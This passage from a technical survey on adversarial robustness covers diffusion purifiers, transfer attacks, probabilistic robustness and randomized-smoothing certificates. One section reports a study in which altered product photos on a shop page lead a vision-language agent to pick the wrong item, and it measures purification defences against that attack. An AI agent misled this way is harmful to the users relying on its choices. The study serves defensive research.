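|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 93.33 | 41.76 | 510 |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | 90.22 | 59.52 | 512 |
| NADD | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 90.22 | 71.09 | 512 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD with EOT | 77 | 22 | 100 |
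| DiffPure | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | PGD with EOT | 81 | 34 | 100 |
| NADD | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 76.23 | 44.23 | 512 |

With DiffPure on ImageNet, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% for the ResNet-50 and 44.39% for the WideResNet. The new figures of 22% and 34% come from only 100 images, so each has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The drop for the ResNet-50 is too large to be sampling error, but the drop for the WideResNet is less certain.

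In NADD's CIFAR-10 results, the choice of attack changes which defence looks better. AutoAttack is usually the tougher test for adversarially trained networks, and one in the comparison keeps 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. For purifiers, PGD with EOT is the tougher test, and NADD keeps 59.52% under it and 71.09% under AutoAttack. An attacker can choose the method, so a fair comparison uses each system's worst result. The adversarially trained network then wins by 63.38% to 59.52%, although NADD leads by almost 8 points when both are tested with AutoAttack.

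The claimed ImageNet record of 44.23% needs similar caution. The NADD paper took its results for earlier purifiers, including 42.15% for an improved purifier by Lee and Kim, from the papers that reported them. The attacks may have differed between papers, which could easily explain a two-point lead. The 44.23% was also measured with AutoAttack, which was by far the weaker attack on CIFAR-10.

NADD's designers state that the defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation, but they also conjecture that noise helps in "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model". An attack misled in this way can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Their experiments can't fully separate this effect from the removal of adversarial examples. Adding noise during the reverse process raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which would happen whether the noise destroyed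 the perturbation or spoiled the attacker's gradient.

The best point to stop NADD's pull towards the input also depends on whether the attack is ℓ∞ or ℓ2. If the pull continues to the end, robust accuracy drops to almost zero, because the purifier rebuilds the perturbation. An attacker who could recreate part of that effect could use it against the purifier. The NADD paper leaves attacks tailored to the method's noise and correction steps to future work.

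New purifiers keep adding computations of this kind. *AMRM-Pure*, for instance, purifies an image by solving an optimisation problem over its pixels, so an exact attack has to differentiate through the optimiser. The history of DiffPure and the energy-based purifier suggests waiting for independent tests before trusting high robustness figures for new purifiers.

### Perturbations that survive purification

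*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why these attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues added random patterns of ±16/255 to images and measured how each purifier's output changed, averaging over ten runs. At some locations the output hardly changed, so the purifier had removed the perturbation. More often, the output moved in the same direction whether the added value was positive or negative, which the paper interprets as smoothing. The remaining locations still responded to the perturbation, and an attacker can exploit them. These responses are the evidence for the earlier point that purifiers rarely restore the clean image. Because the patterns were random and not adversarial, the experiment shows where an attacker could exploit a purifier but not how.

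Different purifiers were vulnerable to similar adversarial images. Wang and colleagues attacked a fast diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then ran the resulting images through eight other purifiers, all protecting the same ResNet-50. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier under test. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

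| Purifier under test | Errors, attack ignores purifiers | Errors, attack built on another purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Divide and Conquer | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| Sample-specific noise | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |

DiffPure mislabels 4.8% of these photographs even without an attack, so the attack that ignored purifiers achieved next to nothing. Judged by that test alone, DiffPure would look almost perfect. Across all eight purifiers, the average error rate rose from about 16% to 79%. (The paper's own average of 80.4% also counts the undefended classifier.)

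The attacker needs a suitable stand-in for the purifier. Attacks that used a simple averaging filter caused only 7.4% errors against DiffPure, presumably because they relied on fine changes that DiffPure removes. With a good stand-in, the attack took 2.3 minutes per image and needed no queries to the target. Keeping the exact purifier secret therefore offers little protection if the attacker can guess its general type, which weakens the "security through obscurity" that Theagarajan and Bhanu fell back on.

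### Web pages read by AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) studies AI agents that read web pages instead of classifiers. Its agent, built on the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, is asked to pick a particular product from a shop page showing five. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation is limited to 64/255, so people can see it but still recognise the product. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

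The main purifier was a version of Divide and Conquer shortened to four denoising steps. Lin and colleagues simulated attackers who know the defence by computing exact gradients through every denoising step, much as Du and colleagues had. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
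| The same with more background noise | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion with uniform noise | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Sample-specific noise | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |

The diffusion purifiers do much better here than compression or plain noise, even against an attacker who knows them. The figures are imprecise because there are so few pages, and the 95% interval for the 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. But the difference between 57.5% and JPEG's 8.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

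Two of the ideas for choosing where to add noise, or how much, did not help. Removing the mask that tells Divide and Conquer where to add more noise made no clear difference. Against attackers who didn't know the defence, sample-specific noise reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed amount of noise chosen to reduce clean accuracy equally. The sample-specific method is supposed to detect attacked images and purify them more, but it chose almost the same noise level for them as for clean images. Its estimator failed to distinguish a smooth, fairly visible perturbation from the picture itself.

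Purification itself can also reduce accuracy on such pages. Diffusion models often work at 256 × 256 pixels, and shrinking the input to that size lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Processing the image in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points with a vote over 20 purifications and to 10.8 points with an average over four.

Lin and colleagues treat the accuracy figures for informed attackers as upper bounds, and their checks support this. They ran the attack for three times as long, with an extra restart, on 20 pages where the purifiers had nearly always withstood it. Accuracy fell by 15 points for uniform noise and by 2.5 points for Divide and Conquer. They did not report this check for the version with more background noise, so its 80.8%, the best result in the table, most needs testing with a stronger attack.

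## Robustness as the share of perturbations a classifier withstands

Many disturbances to an image, such as sensor noise, camera vibration and temperature drift, involve no attacker. An operator then mostly needs to know how often the classifier fails. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, or to verify one of that size, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to sell the car. Probabilistic robustness (PR) gives the manufacturer a failure rate to compare with an acceptable level of risk.

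### Definition and plain sampling

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, PR is the probability that the classifier still answers $y$ after a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution $p$. Webb and colleagues express failure through a margin:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim p}\big[s(x+\delta) < 0\big], \qquad s(x') = \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x') - z_y(x').$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ before the softmax. The classifier fails when the margin $s$ is zero or more, because another label then scores at least as high as the correct one. When $s$ is just below zero, the correct label scores only slightly higher than the runner-up.

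The obvious way to estimate PR is to draw $N$ perturbations, classify each perturbed image and count the failures. If 37 of 10,000 draws fail, the estimated failure probability is 0.0037 and PR is 0.9963. If no draw fails, the estimate is zero, but the true failure probability $q$ may not be. A classifier survives $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% for 10,000 draws gives

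$$(1-q)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003.$$

If none of $N$ random perturbations of an image causes a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below roughly $3/N$. For 10,000 draws, this bound is about 0.0003. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million draws for a single image.

Estimating a small failure probability takes even more draws than bounding it. With $N$ draws and a failure probability of $q$, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Nq}$, so estimating a rate of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million draws.

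### Estimating rare failures

Webb and colleagues adapted multi-level splitting, a technique from 1951 that writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. With their usual settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from $p$ and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins. The lowest margin among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin below the level.
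4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, where the classifier fails.

Suppose five rounds each keep a tenth of the perturbations, and 30% of those in the next round are failures. The estimated failure probability is then $0.1^5 \times 0.3$, or three in a million. Estimating a failure rate of one in a trillion takes about twice as many rounds as estimating a rate of one in a million, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as many draws.

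The third stage needs many random steps, because copies that stay too close together bias the estimate. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many numbers. The procedure also needs a stopping rule, since it would run forever if no failure existed. Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a threshold and then report zero. In one experiment the threshold was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$.

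The method was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures even with ten billion draws, and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. A failure found by either method proves that the property can fail, but finding none is only statistical evidence that it cannot.

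PR can also be measured when computing a certificate is infeasible. Webb and colleagues tracked the robustness of an MNIST network while a certified training method made it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For perturbations of up to 0.3, robustness began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data. The certification method ran out of memory at that radius, so it could not have detected the decline.

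Mangal and colleagues proposed a different way to find rare failures. Their algorithm first computes a region that contains every failure but is usually too large. It then uses importance sampling, which draws more often from the region of interest and corrects for this in the final estimate. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly to inputs with many dimensions.

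### When nobody knows the distribution

A PR figure is hard to interpret without knowing the noise distribution. In PRBench, their benchmark of training methods, Zhang and colleagues measured PR for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using only images that the network labels correctly without noise. At a radius of 8/255, average PR was 97.6% for uniform noise, 96.2% for Gaussian noise and 96.0% for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. At a radius of 0.12 (about 31/255), it was 47.1%, 30.6% and 29.8%, respectively.

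Real disturbances can also depend on the image. Noise may be stronger in dark areas, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that researchers mostly use uniform or Gaussian noise for illustration and expect the operator to supply a realistic distribution, which is often impossible. They propose to take the worst distribution in an admissible set $\mathcal{P}$:

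$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr_{\delta \sim p}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) is the lowest PR over a set of perturbation distributions. If PR is 0.999 for uniform noise, 0.998 for Gaussian noise and 0.95 for blur, NPPR over the three is 0.95. NPPR is never lower than worst-case robustness, which is 1 if the classifier withstands every perturbation in the ball and 0 otherwise. The two are equal if the set includes every distribution that puts all its probability on a single perturbation.

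Wang and colleagues search for the worst distribution among mixtures of Gaussian clusters. In the version that adapts to each image, a small network takes the image as input and outputs the weight, centre and spread of each cluster. The program draws perturbations from the mixture, enlarges them to image size and keeps them inside the ball. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the classifier's margin in favour of the correct label.

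The result depends heavily on how narrow a cluster may become. A very narrow cluster centred on an adversarial example makes the classifier fail almost every time, so NPPR then gives nearly the same result as a worst-case test. An operator who wants a less strict test has to assume a limit on how concentrated a realistic disturbance can be, which is a weaker assumption than a full distribution.

The search may also miss the worst distribution and so overestimate NPPR, just as a weak attack overestimates worst-case robustness. Adding clusters may make the search easier, but it doesn't lower the true minimum for a single image. The PR of a mixture is the weighted average of its clusters' PRs, so it can't be lower than the PR of the worst cluster.

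### Training that ignores a small fraction of perturbations

The simplest way to train for PR is to add a random perturbation to each training image, which PRBench calls corruption training. This lowers the average loss under noise. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, looked for something between this average and the worst case. They count an image as a failure only if the classifier gets more than a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations wrong:

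$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta \sim p}\big[f(x+\delta) \ne y\big] > \rho\Big].$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, a classifier that withstands 99.5% of perturbations of a frog photograph succeeds on that photograph. One that withstands 98% fails.

Taken literally, the objective can even count a misclassified clean image as a success, because the clean image is a single point and has probability zero under a continuous distribution. If the photograph lies in a sliver that the classifier labels "truck", and the sliver takes up 0.5% of the ball, the objective counts the image as a success. An operator could fix this by also counting an image as a failure whenever the classifier gets the clean version wrong.

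#### Why the last one percent is expensive

Robey and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the images of each class form a Gaussian cloud and perturbations are uniform over an ℓ2 ball. The following example applies their formulas to two equally common classes in 3,072 dimensions. Each class has unit spread and a centre at a distance of 2 from the boundary, and the attack limit is 1.

| What the classifier must withstand | Safe distance from the boundary | Error rate |
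|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 2.3% |
| 99% of perturbations | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| All but one in a million | 0.086 | 2.8% |
| All perturbations | 1 | 15.9% |

In high dimensions, a random perturbation barely moves the image towards the boundary, because almost all of its length lies in other directions. An attacker can direct the whole perturbation towards the boundary. Robey and colleagues proved that for any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the difference between the error rate under their criterion and the lowest possible clean error rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the dimension $d$ grows, but that it does not vanish for $\rho = 0$.

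The same classifier is the best one in every row of the table, even though the criterion gets stricter, so worst-case training would not reduce clean accuracy here. The paper presents the result as overcoming the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but this example has no such trade-off. When one class is more common than the other, the best boundary does depend on the criterion. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and Gaussian data, so we cannot use it to predict how much accuracy a network loses on photographs.

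Robey and colleagues' result on the amount of training data is also limited to sets of candidate classifiers constructed for the proof, with a different set for each $\rho_0$ below one half. For each set, worst-case learning needs a number of examples that grows with $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$, which is about 20 when $\rho_0$ is one in a million. Learning with any $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ needs only a fixed number, as ordinary learning does. The theorem shows that PR can be much easier to learn than worst-case robustness, but not that it is easier for neural networks in general.

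#### A loss that gradient descent can handle

The objective only counts failures, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to improve. Robey and colleagues first replaced the count with a loss threshold, the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. This is still hard to optimise, so they used an upper bound from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$:

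$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho} = \min_{\alpha} \; \Big\{ \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\big[\max(L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For each training image, the program draws random perturbations and adjusts $\alpha$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the network using only the losses above $\alpha$. The program doesn't need an attack, but it has to run the network on every draw.

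CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the threshold, but it can be far above it. If the loss is 0.1 on 95% of perturbations and 4 on the rest, then with $\rho = 0.05$ the threshold is 0.1, because the objective excludes the worst 5%. CVaR is 4, because it averages exactly those excluded losses. The method therefore gives rare failures more weight in training than its stated aim requires.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as percentages of all test images. "Adversarial training" refers to the PGD version, and DALE is the adversarial-training variant that did best on the last measure.

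| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Withstands at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Corruption | 94.21 | 1.08 | 79.19 |
| Adversarial training | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 50.02 | 82.90 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

CVaR training beat the best alternative by 5.65 points on the last measure and lost little clean accuracy. But it offers no protection against an attacker, with only 0.71% accuracy under PGD. Its lead was 1.8 points on house numbers and only 0.2 points on MNIST, where adversarial training kept 94.45% accuracy under PGD, compared with 26.03% for CVaR.

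### Looking for the largest failure region

A method called AT-PR, presented at the vision conference ICCV in 2025, adapts adversarial training to PR. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in PRBench, ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, while AT-PR looks for the centre of the largest ball in which every image fools the classifier:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} k \Big] \quad \text{where the classifier fails everywhere within } k \text{ of } x+\delta.$$

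The program runs PGD from several starting points to find a few adversarial examples. From each one, it follows the gradient to the nearest point that the classifier labels correctly. The network then trains on the example with the longest path, which lies deepest inside a failure region. This is meant to remove the largest failure regions and so reduce the share of perturbations that cause errors.

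However, $k$ is only loosely related to that share. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball with half the perturbation ball's radius has $2^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-925}$, of the perturbation ball's volume. A failure region that noticeably lowers PR must therefore be much larger than any such ball inside it. AT-PR may find examples in these large regions, but $k$ doesn't measure how large they are.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

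In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), Zhang and colleagues start from a lower bound on PR. They define a "distance" distribution, a Gaussian centred on the clean image, and a "victim" distribution that gives more probability to images with a high classifier loss. Adversarial examples come from the overlap of the two, so pushing the distributions apart should make such examples rarer. Their theorem states this using the KL divergence between them:

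$$\mathrm{PR} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\log Z_{\mathrm{vic}} - H(p_{\mathrm{dis}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{vic}})}{\gamma_*}.$$

$Z_{\mathrm{vic}}$ makes the victim distribution sum to one, $H$ is the entropy of the distance distribution, and $\gamma_*$ is the smallest scaled loss that a misclassified image can have. The scale is a constant $c_2$, which is 0.42 in the experiments.

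Expanding the KL divergence makes the bound much simpler. The normalising constant and the entropy cancel, and the numerator becomes $c_2$ times the average loss under the distance distribution. Since a misclassified image has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{PR} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]}{\ln 2}.$$

This is the argument used earlier to limit the error rate of a purifier with a low PAR loss. The best way to raise the bound is to reduce the average loss under Gaussian noise, which corruption training with Gaussian noise does directly.

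PAT starts from random pixels and takes 100 small steps, each of which adds a little noise and moves the image towards the original and towards higher classifier loss. The samples therefore include more high-loss images than plain noise would produce. To correct for this, the theory weights each sample by $e^{-c_2 L}$, where $L$ is its loss, so high-loss images count less. If two perturbations of one image have losses of 1 and 6, the one with loss 6 gets 12% of the weight of the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough samples per image, this correction recovers the gradient of the average loss under Gaussian noise.

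The implementation applies the correction only weakly. To save time, it makes one adversarial example per image and compares weights across images. With the full weighting, the images that are hardest to classify would have almost no influence on training. To avoid this, the implementation replaces $c_2$ with 0.001, so the example with a loss of 6 gets 99.5% of the weight of the one with a loss of 1. Under the objective that an appendix to the paper gives for the limit of large batches, a perturbation with a loss of 6 still counts about eight times as much as an equally common perturbation of the same image with a loss of 1. In practice, PAT is therefore a form of adversarial training with softer attacks, and it does little to reduce the influence of extreme examples.

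The next table compares PAT with adversarial training and the best result among six other robust training methods. The figures are percentages. PR is measured with perturbations of scale 0.2, about 51 steps per pixel value.

| Data and network | PR, adversarial training | PR, best other method | PR, PAT | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
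| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03 | 78.77 | 80.62 | 45.80 | 32.53 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 79.98 | 81.93 | 82.19 | 46.54 | 31.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90 | 56.24 | 59.78 | 22.48 | 17.50 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 58.99 | 66.51 | 67.12 | 24.04 | 17.26 |

PAT has the highest PR in all four settings, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from 0.3 to 3.5 points, and is at most 0.32 points at a scale of 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD is 5 to 15 points lower than that of adversarial training. The comparison omits corruption training, the most direct way to pursue the paper's objective.

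Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the weighting. Removing it lowered PR at scale 0.2 by 3.1 points for the larger network on CIFAR-100, but raised PR by 0.05 points for the ResNet-18. The weights differ by half a percent, which seems too little to explain a three-point change. The paper reports one figure per setting with no range over repeated runs, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the effect.

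### Does ordinary adversarial training already provide PR?

PRBench compares 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. It estimates probabilistic robustness (PR) from 100 random perturbations per image and measures robust accuracy with four attacks. Adversarial training, although designed for the worst case, usually gave higher PR than methods designed for PR. The paper therefore suggests that PR comes "for free" with adversarial training and that there may be little practical need for specialised training. It calls this a bold hypothesis and limits it to the settings tested.

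The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. PR is for uniform noise, and all figures except training time are percentages. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training in which the attack is designed to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 3 |
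| Corruption, uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 160 |
| Adversarial training | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 27 |

These results favour adversarial training. Its PR stays high far beyond the radius used in training, and also under Gaussian and Laplace noise. Unlike corruption and CVaR training, it keeps some accuracy under AutoAttack. AT-PR combines high PR with better clean accuracy than standard adversarial training, but KL-PGD does about as well in a sixth of the time.

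CVaR's results also show how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. The same network had 41.79% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, 33.45% under 20 steps and 0% under AutoAttack.

#### The images that PRBench leaves out

The case for "free" PR depends on which images count. PRBench measures PR only on images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, so a classifier that mislabels half the clean images can still have a PR of 99%. Robey and colleagues divide by the total number of test images instead, so mislabeling a clean image counts as a failure.

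PRBench treats this as a flaw because a classifier that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust. But Robey and colleagues' formula requires the correct label, so it doesn't reward such a classifier. PRBench's measure is meant to separate robustness from accuracy, while Robey and colleagues' is meant to show an operator how often the classifier can be relied on.

In Robey and colleagues' data, adversarial training withstands at least 99% of perturbations on 82.32% of all images, compared with 88.55% for CVaR. Dividing by clean accuracy reverses the ranking, giving 97.6% for adversarial training and 94.4% for CVaR.

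Conversely, for PRBench, multiplying clean accuracy by PR gives roughly the share of correct answers on noisy images, leaving out the few images that the network classifies correctly only with noise added. The table shows this percentage for ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-50 is a set of larger photographs in 50 classes.

| Data | Noise radius | Ordinary training | Corruption, uniform noise | Adversarial training |
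|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 44.6 | 66.4 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 64.6 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.12 | 16.9 | 30.4 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-50 | 8/255 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-50 | 0.12 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 58.8 |

At 8/255, adversarial training gives fewer correct answers than ordinary training on all three datasets, because the extra errors on clean inputs outweigh the gain in robustness. When the noise is much stronger, adversarial training gives more correct answers on the CIFAR datasets but still fewer on ImageNet-50.

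This comparison is somewhat unfair to corruption training at the larger radius, because its networks were trained with uniform noise of only 8/255. Training with Gaussian noise instead raises the share at 0.12 on CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 79.6%, level with adversarial training. KL-PGD reaches 82.9%.

Large pre-trained networks may have less need for robust training. In PRBench, a large vision transformer without any robust training is about 86.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 0.12. With adversarial training, the same network is 85.6% accurate, and training takes over eleven times as long per pass.

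#### Overfitting and small samples

PRBench also argues that specialised methods generalise better from training images to test images. It reports that PR at 8/255 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images for adversarial training, compared with 4.83 points for corruption training. But test PR for adversarial training is already 99.63%, so the gap could be at most 0.37 points. The 11.4-point figure must therefore include images that the classifier gets wrong without noise, and it probably reflects ordinary overfitting more than a loss of robustness.

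Drawing 100 samples per image is enough to estimate an average over thousands of images, but too few to judge a single image strictly. PRBench also reports the share of images with a PR of at least 99%, which allows at most one failure in 100 draws. An image with a true failure rate of 3% passes this test about 19% of the time, so small differences between methods on this measure are less reliable than differences in average PR. Claims about failures rarer than one in a thousand would need far more draws or multi-level splitting.

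Corruption training is the best supported choice for an operator who faces only mild random noise. It adds almost no training time and keeps clean accuracy high. The evidence for the more elaborate specialised methods is weaker. CVaR did well in Robey and colleagues' tests, but in PRBench it had lower clean accuracy and lower PR than corruption training on this ResNet-18, and took about 20 times as long. If the noise may be strong or an attacker may be present, adversarial training or KL-PGD is the better choice, though both make more errors on clean images.

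## Certificates from randomized smoothing with a denoiser

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, which turns accuracy under random noise into protection against an attacker who chooses the perturbation. A high PR does not provide this protection. With a denoiser placed before the classifier, the method also works for classifiers that are already deployed. PAR also aimed to protect deployed classifiers, but its purifiers came without a guarantee.

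### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy, and classify them. Call the most common label A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability that the classifier answers A on a noisy copy. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
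4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return A and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch is necessary because the label that happens to win a small vote tends to have a share that is too high by luck. The certified ℓ2 radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. With $\sigma = 0.5$ (about 128 steps on the 0–255 scale), $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the runner-up gets only 5% of the votes, the radius rises to 0.73. The four-step procedure forgoes this gain by always setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

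The certificate is still useful when an attacker has already changed the image an operator receives, because the clean image gets the same label if it lies within $R$ of the received one. That label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images that get the correct label and have a certified radius of at least $r$.

### Why the radius covers every perturbation

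Suppose there are two labels, and the classifier assigns label A to 90% of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker moves $x$ by $\delta$, so the copies scatter around $x+\delta$. How far can A's share fall?

The most vulnerable classifier would have its 10% of B answers where they gain the most from the move. The move makes a point $x'$ more likely by a factor that grows with $\delta^\top(x'-x)$, which measures how far $x'$ lies in the direction of the attack. The worst classifier therefore answers B everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this boundary is 0.64 from $x$. After the move, the probability of an A vote is

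$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the worst-case classifier, a perturbation of length 0.3 lowers the share of A votes from 90% to 75%. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as many A votes. The worst-case share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than the certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The direction of $\delta$ doesn't matter, because Gaussian noise is the same in all directions.

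Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius one can certify from the vote probabilities alone, because the worst classifier with those probabilities changes its answer just beyond $R$. A particular network may be robust beyond its certified radius.

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, which may even be random. It also holds against an attacker who knows every weight, so an attack designed for this defence cannot invalidate it. But the attacker must not know the noise in advance, and the defender must draw fresh noise for each query.

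### How many votes a radius takes

Estimating $p_A$ from a finite sample reduces the radius slightly. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The sample size matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all $n$ copies vote for A, the largest radius at 99.9% confidence is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big).$$

For $n$ = 100,000, the bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that always outputs A can't get a larger radius from this many votes. With 10,000 votes the limit is 3.2σ, and a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes. The confidence level also allows up to ten of every 10,000 certified images to have a radius that is too large.

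Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain often by using a perturbation slightly shorter than $R$, which brings the vote close to a tie.

### A denoiser in front of a fixed classifier

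The theorem applies to any classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier handles noisy inputs well. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 14, roughly fifteen times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. Ordinary classifiers fail on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier $f$ unchanged and put a denoiser $D$ in front of it:

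$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(D(x+\eta)) = c\big].$$

The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single classifier. The denoiser has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whose distribution the defender knows exactly, rather than the attacker's unknown perturbation.

One of their training losses is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised image and its label for the clean image. This is the PAR loss with Gaussian noise as $p(\delta)$ and the classifier's own label in place of the correct one. With smoothing, a low average loss over $p(\delta)$ gives protection against a perturbation chosen by an attacker, which it did not in PAR. If the average loss over noisy copies of an image is 0.05, the classifier changes its label on at most 7.2% of them, by the argument used earlier for purifiers.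 Then $p_A$ is at least 0.928, and the true radius is at least 1.46σ.

The denoiser raised an ordinary ResNet-50's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to 33% at radius 0.5. Accuracy was 31% when the defender had no access to the classifier's internals and trained the denoiser on substitutes. Cohen and colleagues' retrained network reached 49%, so leaving the classifier unchanged still gave much less robustness. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's, without access to the underlying models.

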